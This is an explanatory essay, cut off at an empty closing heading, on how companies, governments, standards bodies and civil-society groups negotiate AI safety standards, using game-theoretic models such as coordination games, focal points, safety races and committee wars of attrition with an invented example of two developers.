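# How multi-stakeholder negotiation produces AI safety standards and focal points

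## What an AI safety standard is and who takes part in setting it

An AI safety standard is a written, shared specification of what an AI system, or the organisation that builds it, should do to prevent harm. It might describe how a developer tests a model before release, what records the developer keeps, or which faults it must report. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. AI companies, governments, standards bodies, auditors, consumer groups and trade unions negotiate the contents of these standards. On many points, most of them would accept any of several rules but disagree about which one to adopt.

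The official definition in Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is narrower: a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, after the participants have considered objections. Many documents that people call AI safety standards would not meet this definition, because a few companies or a government office wrote them. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards institute, groups standards, codes of practice and regulations under a wider term, "normative document". For a company, the practical difference between these documents is who, if anyone, can make it comply.

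### Five kinds of rule and who can enforce them

ISO/IEC 42001 is a technical standard in the strict sense. The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2023, and it describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. No authority can punish a company for ignoring it. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) points out that standards organisations typically have no power to enforce what they publish, and rely on persuasion and on each firm's wish to match the others. Any pressure to comply comes from customers who ask for a certificate and auditors who can withhold one.

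A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The first for the EU's AI Act is EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, announced the standard's publication in July 2026. EN 18286 deals with nearly the same subject as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission asked for a separate text because the international standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's requirements.

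The legal effect is also different. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the matching requirements of the law, unless they can prove otherwise (a "presumption of conformity"). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that EN 18286 reached this stage and became applicable on 14 October 2026. A company may still ignore the standard and show in some other way that it complies with the Act, because the authorities enforce the Act and not the standard.

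The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers a different group, the developers of models that can serve many purposes. It is also voluntary and also helps companies comply with the Act, but it brings no presumption of conformity, which the European Commission says only harmonised standards provide. The duties behind the code are legally binding, and the Commission enforces them.

Company pledges have the weakest enforcement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of control over their most advanced models: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump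 called the accord morally binding, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise the companies, and no government certification process. A company that breaks its promises therefore risks embarrassment but probably little else.

Finally, a law binds companies whether or not they took part in writing it. One example is the AI Act, which public authorities enforce. Because the Act is less specific than a standard, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for detailed specifications in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity.

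Rules also move between these categories. The signatories of the White House accord accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. So a company has reason to fight over a pledge's wording even if nobody can enforce the pledge today.

### What each party wants

A developer wants to know in advance what a rule will cost, wants its rivals to bear the same cost, and has preferences about the rule's content. Farrell and Simcoe give several reasons why firms that all want a common standard still back different ones. Firms favour designs that protect their existing investments, and they try to delay a standard when a rival is ahead in implementing it. They also like to standardise whatever surrounds their own product, but not the part where they have an edge. Ember, a networking start-up, allegedly joined several standards organisations to keep new standards away from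 its core technology.

These observations come from compatibility standards, such as those that make a plug fit a socket, and they apply only partly to safety rules. The points about investment and head starts apply well. A company that has spent two years building one kind of danger test has good reason to want that test to become the common one. Another point that applies well is that firms grow sceptical of self-interested praise for a design when its performance is hard to measure. It is very hard to measure whether a safety test catches dangerous models.

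Governments want to protect the public, but they also have other goals. The European Commission hopes its standards will set global benchmarks. US officials worry about China. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviews of frontier models in May 2026, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead; he later signed a version without ceremony. A government can also change a standard's text directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a widely used AI Risk Management Framework, and according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's 2025 plan calls for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

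Standards bodies want agreement to be reached through them. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC is called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 countries as participating members and 26 as observers, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 in progress. A committee that measures itself by these counts has some incentive to prefer a text that many countries can accept over a stricter one that fewer can. CEN and CENELEC have had their own joint AI committee, JTC 21, since 2021. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols the internet runs on.

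Auditors are paid to check whether companies meet a standard, so they need requirements that an outsider can verify. At present they may be hired before they have those requirements. The White House accord contains no detailed standard for what an auditor must test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place a month later.

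Consumer groups and trade unions represent people affected by AI systems they did not build or choose. The European consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, pressed for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection and accountability. Vague wording is a problem for these groups because it gives them nothing to hold a company to.

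### How a party gets a seat

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one for each country, and only they vote. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a national body chooses for each committee whether to participate, which obliges it to vote and contribute, or to observe, which entitles it to comment and attend. A company that wants to influence its country's position joins the national group that prepares that position. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, John Deere and Lockheed Martin among the participants in the American group for SC 42.

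Individual experts draft the standards in working groups. A participating national body appoints them, but they act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent it. This rule does not determine how far experts argue for their employers. In Europe, experts likewise join JTC 21 by applying through their national standards body. Commission officials attend its meetings as counsellors and observers but do not help with drafting.

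International associations can apply for liaison status, which lets them participate but not vote. An applicant must be a non-profit organisation, so a single AI company cannot qualify, though an industry association can. Two thirds of the participating national bodies that vote must approve the application. A category A liaison may attend committee meetings, appoint experts and propose new projects. Category B gives intergovernmental organisations access to documents and lets them observe. A category C liaison works inside one working group and cannot lead it. For SC 42, ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Commission in category A. It lists the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law in category C. A committee must treat comments from liaisons like comments from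 national bodies, but a consumer group whose comment the committee rejects cannot vote against the draft.

Anyone may join an IETF working group, and participants act as individuals rather than as members of national delegations. NIST invites public comment on its drafts and then makes the final decision itself.

Some participants need an invitation. The head of an ISO or IEC working group may invite a guest for up to two meetings. Participation in the White House accord was entirely by invitation. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Amazon's Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

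Participants need funding as well as formal access, because the meetings go on for years. One EU programme, StandICT, has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts in information technology standards. That averages about €7,800 each, which would not fund a specialist's participation for long.

### One test for two developers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for the situations these parties face. A small invented example is enough to explain them.

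Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, and a regulator must agree on one test that decides when a model needs extra safeguards. Alder already gives its models a written exam on hazardous biology. Birch runs trials in which volunteers attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help. A government institute has published a third test, a set of practical exercises. Any of the three would be adequate, but if each developer uses its own test, the regulator cannot compare the results, and outsiders will suspect each company of picking the test that its own models pass.

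Now suppose that everyone uses the exam. Birch could switch to its trials, but nobody else could use the results, so it stays with the exam. The same holds for Alder and the regulator. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no party gains by changing its choice alone. Everyone using Birch's trials would also be an equilibrium, as would everyone using the institute's exercises. A coordination game is a situation with several equilibria in which each party does best by matching the others.

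Farrell and Simcoe observe that if nobody minded which test won, the parties could solve the problem by meeting or by agreeing to follow one party's lead. But Alder has already paid for the exam and Birch for the trials. Each would rather share the other's test than have no common test, but would much rather see its own adopted. This is a battle of the sexes, named after a textbook story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The parties may try to win by arguing for their favourite or by committing to it early. For example, Birch might sign a three-year contract with a laboratory and then announce that it can no longer switch tests.

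All of this assumes that each developer values a common test more than the freedom to use its own. The advantage of a common standard is often obvious for plugs and file formats, but the gains are less direct for safety tests (one set of paperwork, one audit, results that customers can compare). A developer that places little value on those gains has no strong reason to coordinate.

A prisoner's dilemma tends to appear after the choice is made. Say that Alder and Birch have agreed on the exam, and that running it properly delays each release by two months. Alder gains by cutting corners whatever Birch does, because it launches first if Birch tests properly and avoids falling behind if Birch doesn't. Birch has the same incentive, yet both companies would rather both test properly than both cut corners. Publishing the agreed rule can be enough in a coordination game, where nobody wants to depart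 from it alone, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to detect and punish anyone who breaks it. Most AI safety rules probably involve some of each problem, so a pledge without penalties can work reasonably well for choosing a common test but badly for making companies run it.

If the deadline is tomorrow and the arguments favour no particular test, Alder will ask itself which test Birch and the regulator expect it to accept, and they will ask the same about Alder. The institute's exercises stand out because they belong to neither company and everyone has already read them. An option that parties expect one another to choose because it stands out is called a focal point. It need not be the best option, because the shared expectation is enough for the parties to settle on it. A round number or a rule already in another country's law could also be a focal point.

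The signatories of the White House accord are in a similar position to Alder and Birch. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't specify a single testing method or a common auditor; the companies promised only to meet regularly and set standards together.

An explanation of any such negotiation must cover both how the parties reach agreement at all, when each can hold out or walk away, and why they choose one rule over another that would also have worked. Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the other. For example, a legal deadline may force Alder and Birch to settle by December, but it doesn't help predict whether they will choose the exam, the trials or the institute's exercises.

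## Game theory of choosing one rule among several

Alder and Birch would both gain from a common test, but each wants that test to be its own. Farrell and Simcoe describe such a situation with three payoffs. Each party gets B if the two choose different options and C if they choose the same one. A party whose favourite becomes the common option gets an additional D. The game has two equilibria, one on each favourite, only if C is larger than B. Otherwise each side keeps its own option.

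How hard the parties fight depends on D. When D is close to zero, almost any way of choosing a rule works. For a safety test, D includes what a developer has already invested in its own test, and perhaps the comfort of knowing that its models pass it.

D also depends on timing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an essay on bargaining between AI developers, argues that parties can agree more easily when they can't yet tell which agreement would favour them. For a similar reason, some standards organisations start early in a technology's life, before firms commit to rival designs. But according to Farrell and Simcoe, firms contribute little at that stage because they see no commercial opportunity, so the work falls to universities and government laboratories.

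### Four ways to reach a common rule

Farrell and Simcoe distinguish four paths to a common standard. They wrote about compatible products, but each path has a counterpart in AI safety.

In a market contest, each side promotes its own option and hopes everyone else will follow. A developer might publish its danger test, persuade customers and governments to rely on the results, and wait for rivals to adopt the same test. A market contest can settle the matter quickly, but buyers may delay if they fear choosing the losing option. For example, the announcement of a rival disc format called DIVX temporarily slowed the adoption of DVDs. The market may also settle on the worse option, though economists dispute how often that happens.

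Negotiation usually takes place in a committee, such as SC 42 or JTC 21 for AI. Committees compare the options openly, which gives some reason to expect better standards from them. A 1988 model by Farrell and Garth Saloner treats the committee as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, even though delay hurts it, until the other gives way. The model predicts that committees reach a common standard more often than markets do, but more slowly.

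The parties can also follow a leader. Wal-Mart helped to standardise radio identification chips by committing to one specification. A government could do the same for AI by buying only from developers that run a particular test, or by writing the test into law. Following a leader avoids deadlock, but the leader may choose badly. Governments in particular may lack expertise, or may lock everyone into the option they backed.

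Finally, the parties can keep their own rules and use converters. In AI, a converter could be a document showing which clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 satisfy which clauses of EN 18286. No party then bears the whole cost of switching. Conversion looks less promising for tests of dangerous capabilities, because you can't tell from a score on a written biology exam how volunteers would have done in a laboratory. A developer could run both tests instead, at roughly double the cost.

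Real cases often mix these paths. The contest between two designs for 56K modems ended in a formal standard that contained parts of both. Nobody knows how common each path is. Farrell and Simcoe cite one count of about 250 compatibility standards in a laptop, of which 20 per cent came from single companies, 44 per cent from industry consortia and 36 per cent from accredited standards bodies.

### A battle of the sexes with numbers

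A payoff table can represent the choice between Alder's exam and Birch's trials. This one leaves out the government institute's exercises for now and assumes that the developers choose simultaneously, without talking. The first number in each cell is Alder's payoff and the second is Birch's.

| | Birch uses the exam | Birch uses the trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder uses the exam** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
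| **Alder uses the trials** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, B is 0, C is 7 and D is 3.

Besides the two equilibria in which the developers match, the game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each developer chooses at random with set probabilities. Those probabilities must leave the other developer indifferent between its two options, or it would pick the better one. If Birch uses the trials with probability q, Alder expects 10 × (1 − q) from the exam and 7 × q from the trials. These are equal when q is 10/17, or about 59 per cent. By the same reasoning, Alder uses the exam with probability 10/17.

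Both developers choose the exam with probability 10/17 × 7/17, or 70/289, and both choose the trials with the same probability. They therefore choose different tests with probability 149/289, slightly more than half. In 49 of those 149 cases, each developer has adopted the test the other prefers. Each has an expected payoff of 70/17, or about 4.1. Either would do better under an agreement to use the other's preferred test, which would give it a payoff of 7.

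Most of this loss arises because neither developer knows which test the other will choose, and little of it comes from their conflict of interest. Even if both developers valued the two tests equally, choosing at random would still produce a mismatch half the time.

A public coin toss would solve the problem if both developers agreed to use it. Each would average 8.5, and neither could gain by ignoring the coin while the other obeyed it. But a developer that expects to win a long argument will refuse the toss. Center on Long-Term Risk makes the general point that any procedure for settling the dispute favours somebody, so choosing a procedure can restart the dispute.

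The order of moves can also determine which rule is chosen. If Alder visibly commits to the exam first, Birch's best reply is to follow, because it then gets 7 rather than 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay therefore predicts coordination when one developer is clearly ahead, and a less certain result when the race is close and both commit before seeing the other's choice.

### How an announcement can select a rule without enforcing it

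The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea of focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) illustrates the coordination problem with two shoppers who lose each other in a department store and could meet at the entrance on any of three floors. The payoffs give them no reason to prefer one floor over the others. Schelling argued that people use details the payoff table leaves out, such as where they met last time or which place is most prominent. He thought this also works when interests conflict. The party that likes the obvious option less may accept it because it expects the other side to insist on it.

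Precedents, round numbers and mediators' drafts all work this way in negotiations over rules, without changing what anyone gains from a given outcome. If both developers used the exam for last year's models, each will expect the other to use it again. Round numbers help when the choice lies on a scale. Two sides haggling over how quickly to report an incident could argue for 27 days or 33, but they are more likely to settle on 30, because with any other number, either side could ask why it shouldn't move a little further. A mediator's draft gives everyone the same text to amend, and a party that wants a different text must persuade the others to abandon the one they have all read.

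A law can do this as well. McAdams observes that economic accounts of law focus on penalties, but solving a coordination problem takes only a change in expectations. If drivers have no custom about which side of the road to use, the state can announce "Drive on the right" without threatening anyone, because a driver who expects the others to obey will want to obey too. He adds that an announcement can help a custom form sooner or upset an existing one. He thinks law coordinates people well because it is public, there is usually only one law on the point, and officials have reputations. The second advantage is weaker for AI safety, where a company may face one announcement from Brussels and another from Washington.

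McAdams doesn't claim that announcements matter more than penalties. He accepts that private bodies can also create focal points, and he calls the experimental support indirect. In a later experiment, *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) found that outside messages tended to produce the outcome they highlighted, even though the players' interests conflicted.

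Gulati, reviewing a later book by McAdams, warns that a government's endorsement may entrench an inferior option. Posner, in another review of the book, *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, recalls that earlier game-theoretic accounts of social norms seemed able to explain too much. The same danger applies here, since almost any rule that wins looks obvious afterwards. The theory is informative only if somebody can identify the obvious option before the parties choose it.

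### Power and the choice among good agreements

The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave a different answer in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which examines international agreement on matters such as broadcasting and the radio spectrum. The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. In the example, the exam (10, 7) and the trials (7, 10) both lie on it. Krasner argued that states often easily see that they should be somewhere on the frontier, but they disagree about which point to choose, and the more powerful states decide.

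He described several ways to use that power. A strong party can decide who takes part, as the White House did when it chose whom to invite to its accord. It can arrange to move first, as Birch would by signing a long contract with a laboratory. Or it can change the payoffs by linking the issue to something else, for example by making market access depend on the rule it prefers.

If Alder is much larger than Birch, Krasner's argument implies that they will choose the exam, while Schelling's may imply that they will choose the institute's neutral exercises. The two explanations are often hard to separate, because a powerful party can make its own option the obvious one by publishing first, translating it into every language and mentioning it at every meeting.

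### The objection that safety is a prisoner's dilemma

A focal point can help parties agree on which test to use, but it won't do much to reduce the temptation to run that test badly.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why developers are tempted to skimp on safety. A careful developer pays for testing and research, may have to limit what its product can do, and may have to give up lucrative products altogether. They stress delay most, because the first company to market may win customers who find it hard to switch, or secure scarce researchers and hardware. They admit that this advantage may not exist, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. If being first brings little advantage, the temptation to skimp is small.

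*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the temptation to cut safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, which every team values at zero. The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

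When capability runs from 0 to 2, their formulas predict that two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of anyone's capability, including their own, will both choose complete safety. Five such teams will each choose a safety level of only 0.4, which makes the probability of disaster 60 per cent. All five would be better off if they all took full precautions, but none will do so alone. Halving the enmity between them cuts the risk to 20 per cent.

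The risk also depends on what the teams know. With two teams and full enmity, it is zero when neither knows any capabilities, about 33 per cent when each knows its own, and about 42 per cent when each knows both. The added information concerns only capabilities, and no team ever learns how careful another has been. These findings therefore don't cover an inspection regime that revealed precautions but kept capabilities confidential. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, which makes skimping on precautions more attractive than it would be in an ordinary market.

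In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a careful pace or an accelerated one. The winner's payoff is W and the other country's is L. If both choose the same pace, each wins half the time. If only one is careful, it wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm, H.

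When the rival is careful, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − x. The country gains (0.5 − x) × (W − L) but suffers harm H. If the gain exceeds H, accelerating is best whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If H is larger, both countries being careful is an equilibrium. For example, if W = 100, L = 40 and x = 0.3, accelerating alone gains 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if H is below 12 and a coordination game if it is above.

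Even in the second case, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium. A country that believes its rival is accelerating will suffer H anyway, so it may as well accelerate too. This coordination game differs from the one between Alder and Birch because the countries do not disagree over which version of care to adopt. Both prefer mutual care, and each need only believe that the other will choose it too. A real negotiation over AI safety may involve both problems.

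The RAND model is deliberately simple. Its two players are identical countries that direct their companies, agree about the risks and know all the payoffs. The model is useful here because it shows that the same parties can face either game, depending on a few quantities that policy might change.

### What makes an agreed rule worth keeping

Suppose Alder and Birch have settled on the exam, and each could save 4 by cutting corners. Four conditions can remove that temptation.

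Market access is one way to enforce a standard. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper by Askell and colleagues, gives the example of an EU directive that barred lead solder from electronics sold in the EU. A manufacturer that kept using lead lost the European market, so its rivals had little to fear from its lower costs. Connector standards such as USB are even more directly self-enforcing, because a nonstandard plug doesn't fit most devices. A badly tested AI model has no such obvious defect, so somebody has to deliberately keep it off the market.

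Liability makes the company that caused an accident pay for it. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers, because that harm doesn't reduce sales. They cite Microsoft's call for regulation of facial recognition. A company that wants to prevent misuse may find the safeguards too expensive if no law requires them and nobody can sue. Liability works less well when courts can't tell who is responsible, or when the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

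Sometimes a whole industry shares the loss from one company's failure, even without a lawsuit. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry created and funded its own inspection body, INPO, because one operator's failure could damage all the others.

Market access and liability both depend on verification, since nobody can exclude or sue a developer for cheating that stays hidden. If an auditor catches half of all cheating, and a developer that is caught loses sales worth 10, cheating costs 5 on average and saves 4. Neither developer then wants to cheat, and the main problem is again choosing the test. If the auditor catches only a third, the expected cost falls to about 3.3 and cheating becomes profitable. Abraham and colleagues add that verification affects what rivals believe about each other. In every version of their game, a country accelerates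 if it thinks its rival will, so a careful country needs a way to prove that it is being careful.

The last condition is that the parties deal with each other repeatedly, with no known final round. Each can then threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. If they know which round is the last, the threat is empty in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues add the complication that AGI could arrive in any round and end the game. In one version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it. With the earlier numbers and a harm of 6, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of passing without AGI, mutual care holds as long as a careful country earns at least 0.67 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If AGI is likely to arrive sooner, and that chance is only 50 per cent, the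 careful country must earn at least 6 more.

Repeated dealing can make an agreement harder to reach, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Parties first bargain over the terms and then have to enforce them. A long future together makes enforcement easier, because a party that cheats has more to lose. It also makes the terms matter more, so each side has more reason to hold out for the ones it prefers.

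The earlier payoffs illustrate this if they are yearly. Birch can accept the exam now and collect 7 a year, or hold out for one year at 0 in the hope of 10 a year afterwards. If the chosen test will last only two years, holding out successfully brings a total of 10, against 14 for accepting now. If it will last ten years, holding out brings 90, against 70. On this reasoning, companies can be expected to agree quickly to a pledge they can quietly drop, and to argue for much longer over a standard with legal force. The conditions that stop cheating can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

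### When a weak common rule is worse than none

A rule that every party can accept is likely to require little more than they already do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes conditions under which such a rule makes products less safe.

Their model has two companies working in sequence. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model and invests in its safety and performance. A specialist then adapts the AI model for a particular use, such as healthcare, and can further improve both. Customers pay more for a safer or better-performing product, and the two companies share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist's AI model, for the specialist's product, or for both.

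In the simplest example, the generalist and the specialist split the revenue equally, and the cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount a company does. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches the market with 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires 0.4 units in the finished product and nothing from the generalist. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 in any case, so it stops investing in safety to save the cost. The specialist does just enough to comply, and the product ends up with 0.4 units instead of 0.5. The formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this example.

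A stricter rule that covers both companies does better. If the generalist must provide 0.5 units and the finished product must have 1, safety doubles, and each company's net gain from the safety work rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do its share. The rule binds both, as an enforceable agreement would in a prisoner's dilemma.

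Laufer and colleagues prove that regulation can backfire whenever costs have this squared form and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Letting the companies renegotiate their revenue shares doesn't prevent this. Regulation can backfire when it covers the specialist alone or both companies, but not when it covers only the generalist.

Other assumptions limit how far this result applies to real regulation. Safety is a single number that everyone can observe, and penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule. The specialist can add safety but can't remove it, although the paper notes that adapting a model sometimes weakens its safeguards. The analysis mostly concerns one generalist and one specialist, so no rival generalist can win customers by offering a safer model. And if customers would pay nothing for safety, developers would make no voluntary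 safety effort for a weak rule to displace. The result is a reason to check whom a proposed standard covers and whether its minimum exceeds current practice, rather than a prediction that weak standards usually do harm.

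## How committees decide: delay, vetoes, voting rules and binding effect

Whether a standard requires more than companies already do usually depends on what committee members can do when they disagree. Most standards committees work by consensus, so a member that keeps objecting can delay a standard for a long time. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites an IEC annual report that put the average development time in 1991 at 87 months.

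Standards bodies discourage members from paying each other to give way, as one side could in most commercial disputes. Competition authorities might object to such payments because consumers seldom take part in the negotiations, and a firm might submit a weak proposal just to be paid for withdrawing it. Members can sometimes compromise on substance instead, for example by leaving certain details to each vendor, but otherwise one side has to concede.

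### Holding out until the other side concedes

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, first modelled this as a war of attrition. Suppose Alder and Birch sit on a committee that must adopt either the exam or the trials. Winning is worth 10 and conceding 7, as before, but each month without a decision reduces each side's payoff by 0.25.

A developer that holds out for another month loses 0.25 but gains 3 if its rival gives up. It is indifferent between waiting and conceding if the chance of the rival giving up is 0.25/3, or 1/12 a month. In the symmetric equilibrium both developers concede at this rate, because at any other rate the rival would strictly prefer either waiting or conceding. Agreement then takes six months on average, and about one dispute in seven lasts more than a year.

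Six months of delay reduces each side's payoff by 1.5. Before the dispute starts, each side has an even chance of getting 10 or 7, which averages 8.5. Subtracting the loss from delay leaves an expected payoff of 7. Each side could get the same 7 by conceding on the first day, or an average of 8.5 by settling the dispute with a coin toss.

Making each month of delay more harmful doesn't reduce the total loss. If each month lowered each developer's payoff by 0.5, they would settle in three months on average and still lose 1.5 each. The loss depends on the gap between the payoffs from winning and conceding. If winning were worth 13, perhaps because the chosen test was about to become law, the average delay at the original monthly loss would double to a year, and each side would still expect only 7.

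The game also has an equilibrium without delay, in which one side never concedes, so the other gives way at once. Farrell and Simcoe think this may well happen when everyone sees one participant as the natural standard-setter. They suggest that IBM once held that position in computing and AT&T in American telecommunications. The focal point is then a company, and the others accept whatever it proposes.

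Farrell and Saloner found that committees do better than markets even after accounting for the harm from delay. In their model, a committee does better still if members can also commit to an option on their own at any time during the negotiation. For example, Alder could start publishing exam results while the committee is still meeting, which would give Birch a reason to stop arguing.

All these results assume that both sides would rather have either standard than none. A developer that prefers no safety rule loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to concede. A war of attrition between a party that wants a rule and a party that doesn't ends with no rule, or with a rule that has little effect on the reluctant party. Someone outside the committee can change this by threatening to impose a rule if the members fail to agree.

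### When waiting picks the better proposal

The coin toss looks attractive partly because the example treats the two tests as equally good. Farrell and Simcoe drop that assumption. In their model, each side privately knows the quality of its own proposal. The chosen proposal's quality determines both sides' payoffs, but its sponsor gets a larger share than the loser.

A side with a better proposal gains more from winning, while what it gets by conceding depends only on the quality of its rival's proposal. It therefore holds out longer, the side with the worse proposal concedes first, and the committee adopts the better one. How long this takes depends on vested interest, which Farrell and Simcoe define as the difference between the winner's and loser's shares, divided by the loser's share. When there is no vested interest, both sides want the better proposal and there is no delay.

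They then add a neutral member who can't tell which proposal is better but can stop the contest at any time and pick one at random. This member should let the contest run for a while, because sides with the weakest proposals drop out early. If both sides are still holding out after that, both proposals are probably good, and finding out which is slightly better isn't worth the wait.

The table applies their formulas to proposals whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each figure is the expected quality of the chosen proposal, discounted for the time spent choosing it. An instant and perfect choice would score 0.67.

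| Winner's share compared with loser's | Coin toss at once | Hold out until one side concedes | Hold out, then coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 7 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

A long argument is worthwhile when vested interest is moderate, but worse than tossing a coin on the first day when it is strong. The neutral member helps considerably when vested interest is strong. If the parties discount the future at 10 per cent a year, that member should step in after about 18 months when vested interest is moderate and about 10 months when it is strong.

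Real committees are unlikely to adopt an openly random rule, because firms might refuse to follow a standard chosen by coin flip, or submit poor proposals in the hope of getting lucky. Farrell and Simcoe suggest three more practical versions. A government agency can set a deadline after which it will choose the standard itself. A standards body can give neutral participants enough votes to break a tie. A large customer can back one option and let the market follow.

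In their model, an immediate random choice also gives the two sides a stronger incentive to improve their proposals than a long contest decided by quality. An improvement benefits its sponsor only if the proposal wins, and the long delay shrinks that benefit. Improving the losing proposal is harmful, because it only makes the loser hold out longer.

This reasoning may apply only partly to safety. Willingness to wait reveals quality only if nothing else affects it, and Farrell and Simcoe concede that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, which favours the large firms' proposals. Quality in their model also means value to the two sponsors. A test that catches dangerous models more often may protect the public without earning anything for its sponsor, who then has no reason to hold out longer for it. Delay therefore selects the proposal that its sponsor values most,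 which may not be the safest.

### Choosing a friendly committee

A company that expects to lose in one committee can take its proposal to another. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this "forum shopping" in 2006. As *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) describes their model, a friendly body is likely to endorse the proposal, but a more legitimate body has more influence on the firms deciding whether to adopt it. The company therefore picks the friendliest body whose endorsement will still persuade those firms.

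In an invented example, buyers think there is a 40 per cent chance that Alder's exam is sound. They gain 10 by relying on a sound test and lose 10 by relying on an unsound one, so they would expect to lose 2 by relying on Alder's, and they ignore it. An endorsement from a body that approves everything would not change their minds. A body that approves every sound test and half of the unsound ones would. Out of 100 tests like Alder's, it would approve 40 sound ones and 30 unsound ones, so an approved test would have a 57 per cent chance of being sound, and buyers would use it. A perfectly strict body would also persuade them, but it would approve only 40 tests in 100 rather than 70. If Alder isn't certain that its exam is sound, it will choose the laxer body. It could even choose one that approves just under two thirds of unsound tests, and buyers would still use the exam if it were approved.

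If the buyers had started at 60 per cent, Alder would have needed no scrutiny. So companies with good reputations can use the most lenient bodies, while less trusted companies have to use stricter ones.

Simcoe writes that a body's credibility can come from the presence of important firms, past success and a fair process. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), for example, accredits only organisations with open participation, a balance of interests and an appeals procedure. These protections take time. Simcoe reports that in the two decades before 2013 accredited organisations lost ground to less formal consortia, especially in information technology, and responded by streamlining their procedures.

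Forum shopping is harder when a law specifies which organisations can write the standards. A developer could ask a group of AI companies to endorse its test, but the endorsement would not bring the EU's presumption of conformity, because only recognised organisations can write harmonised standards.

### The two tests at ISO and IEC

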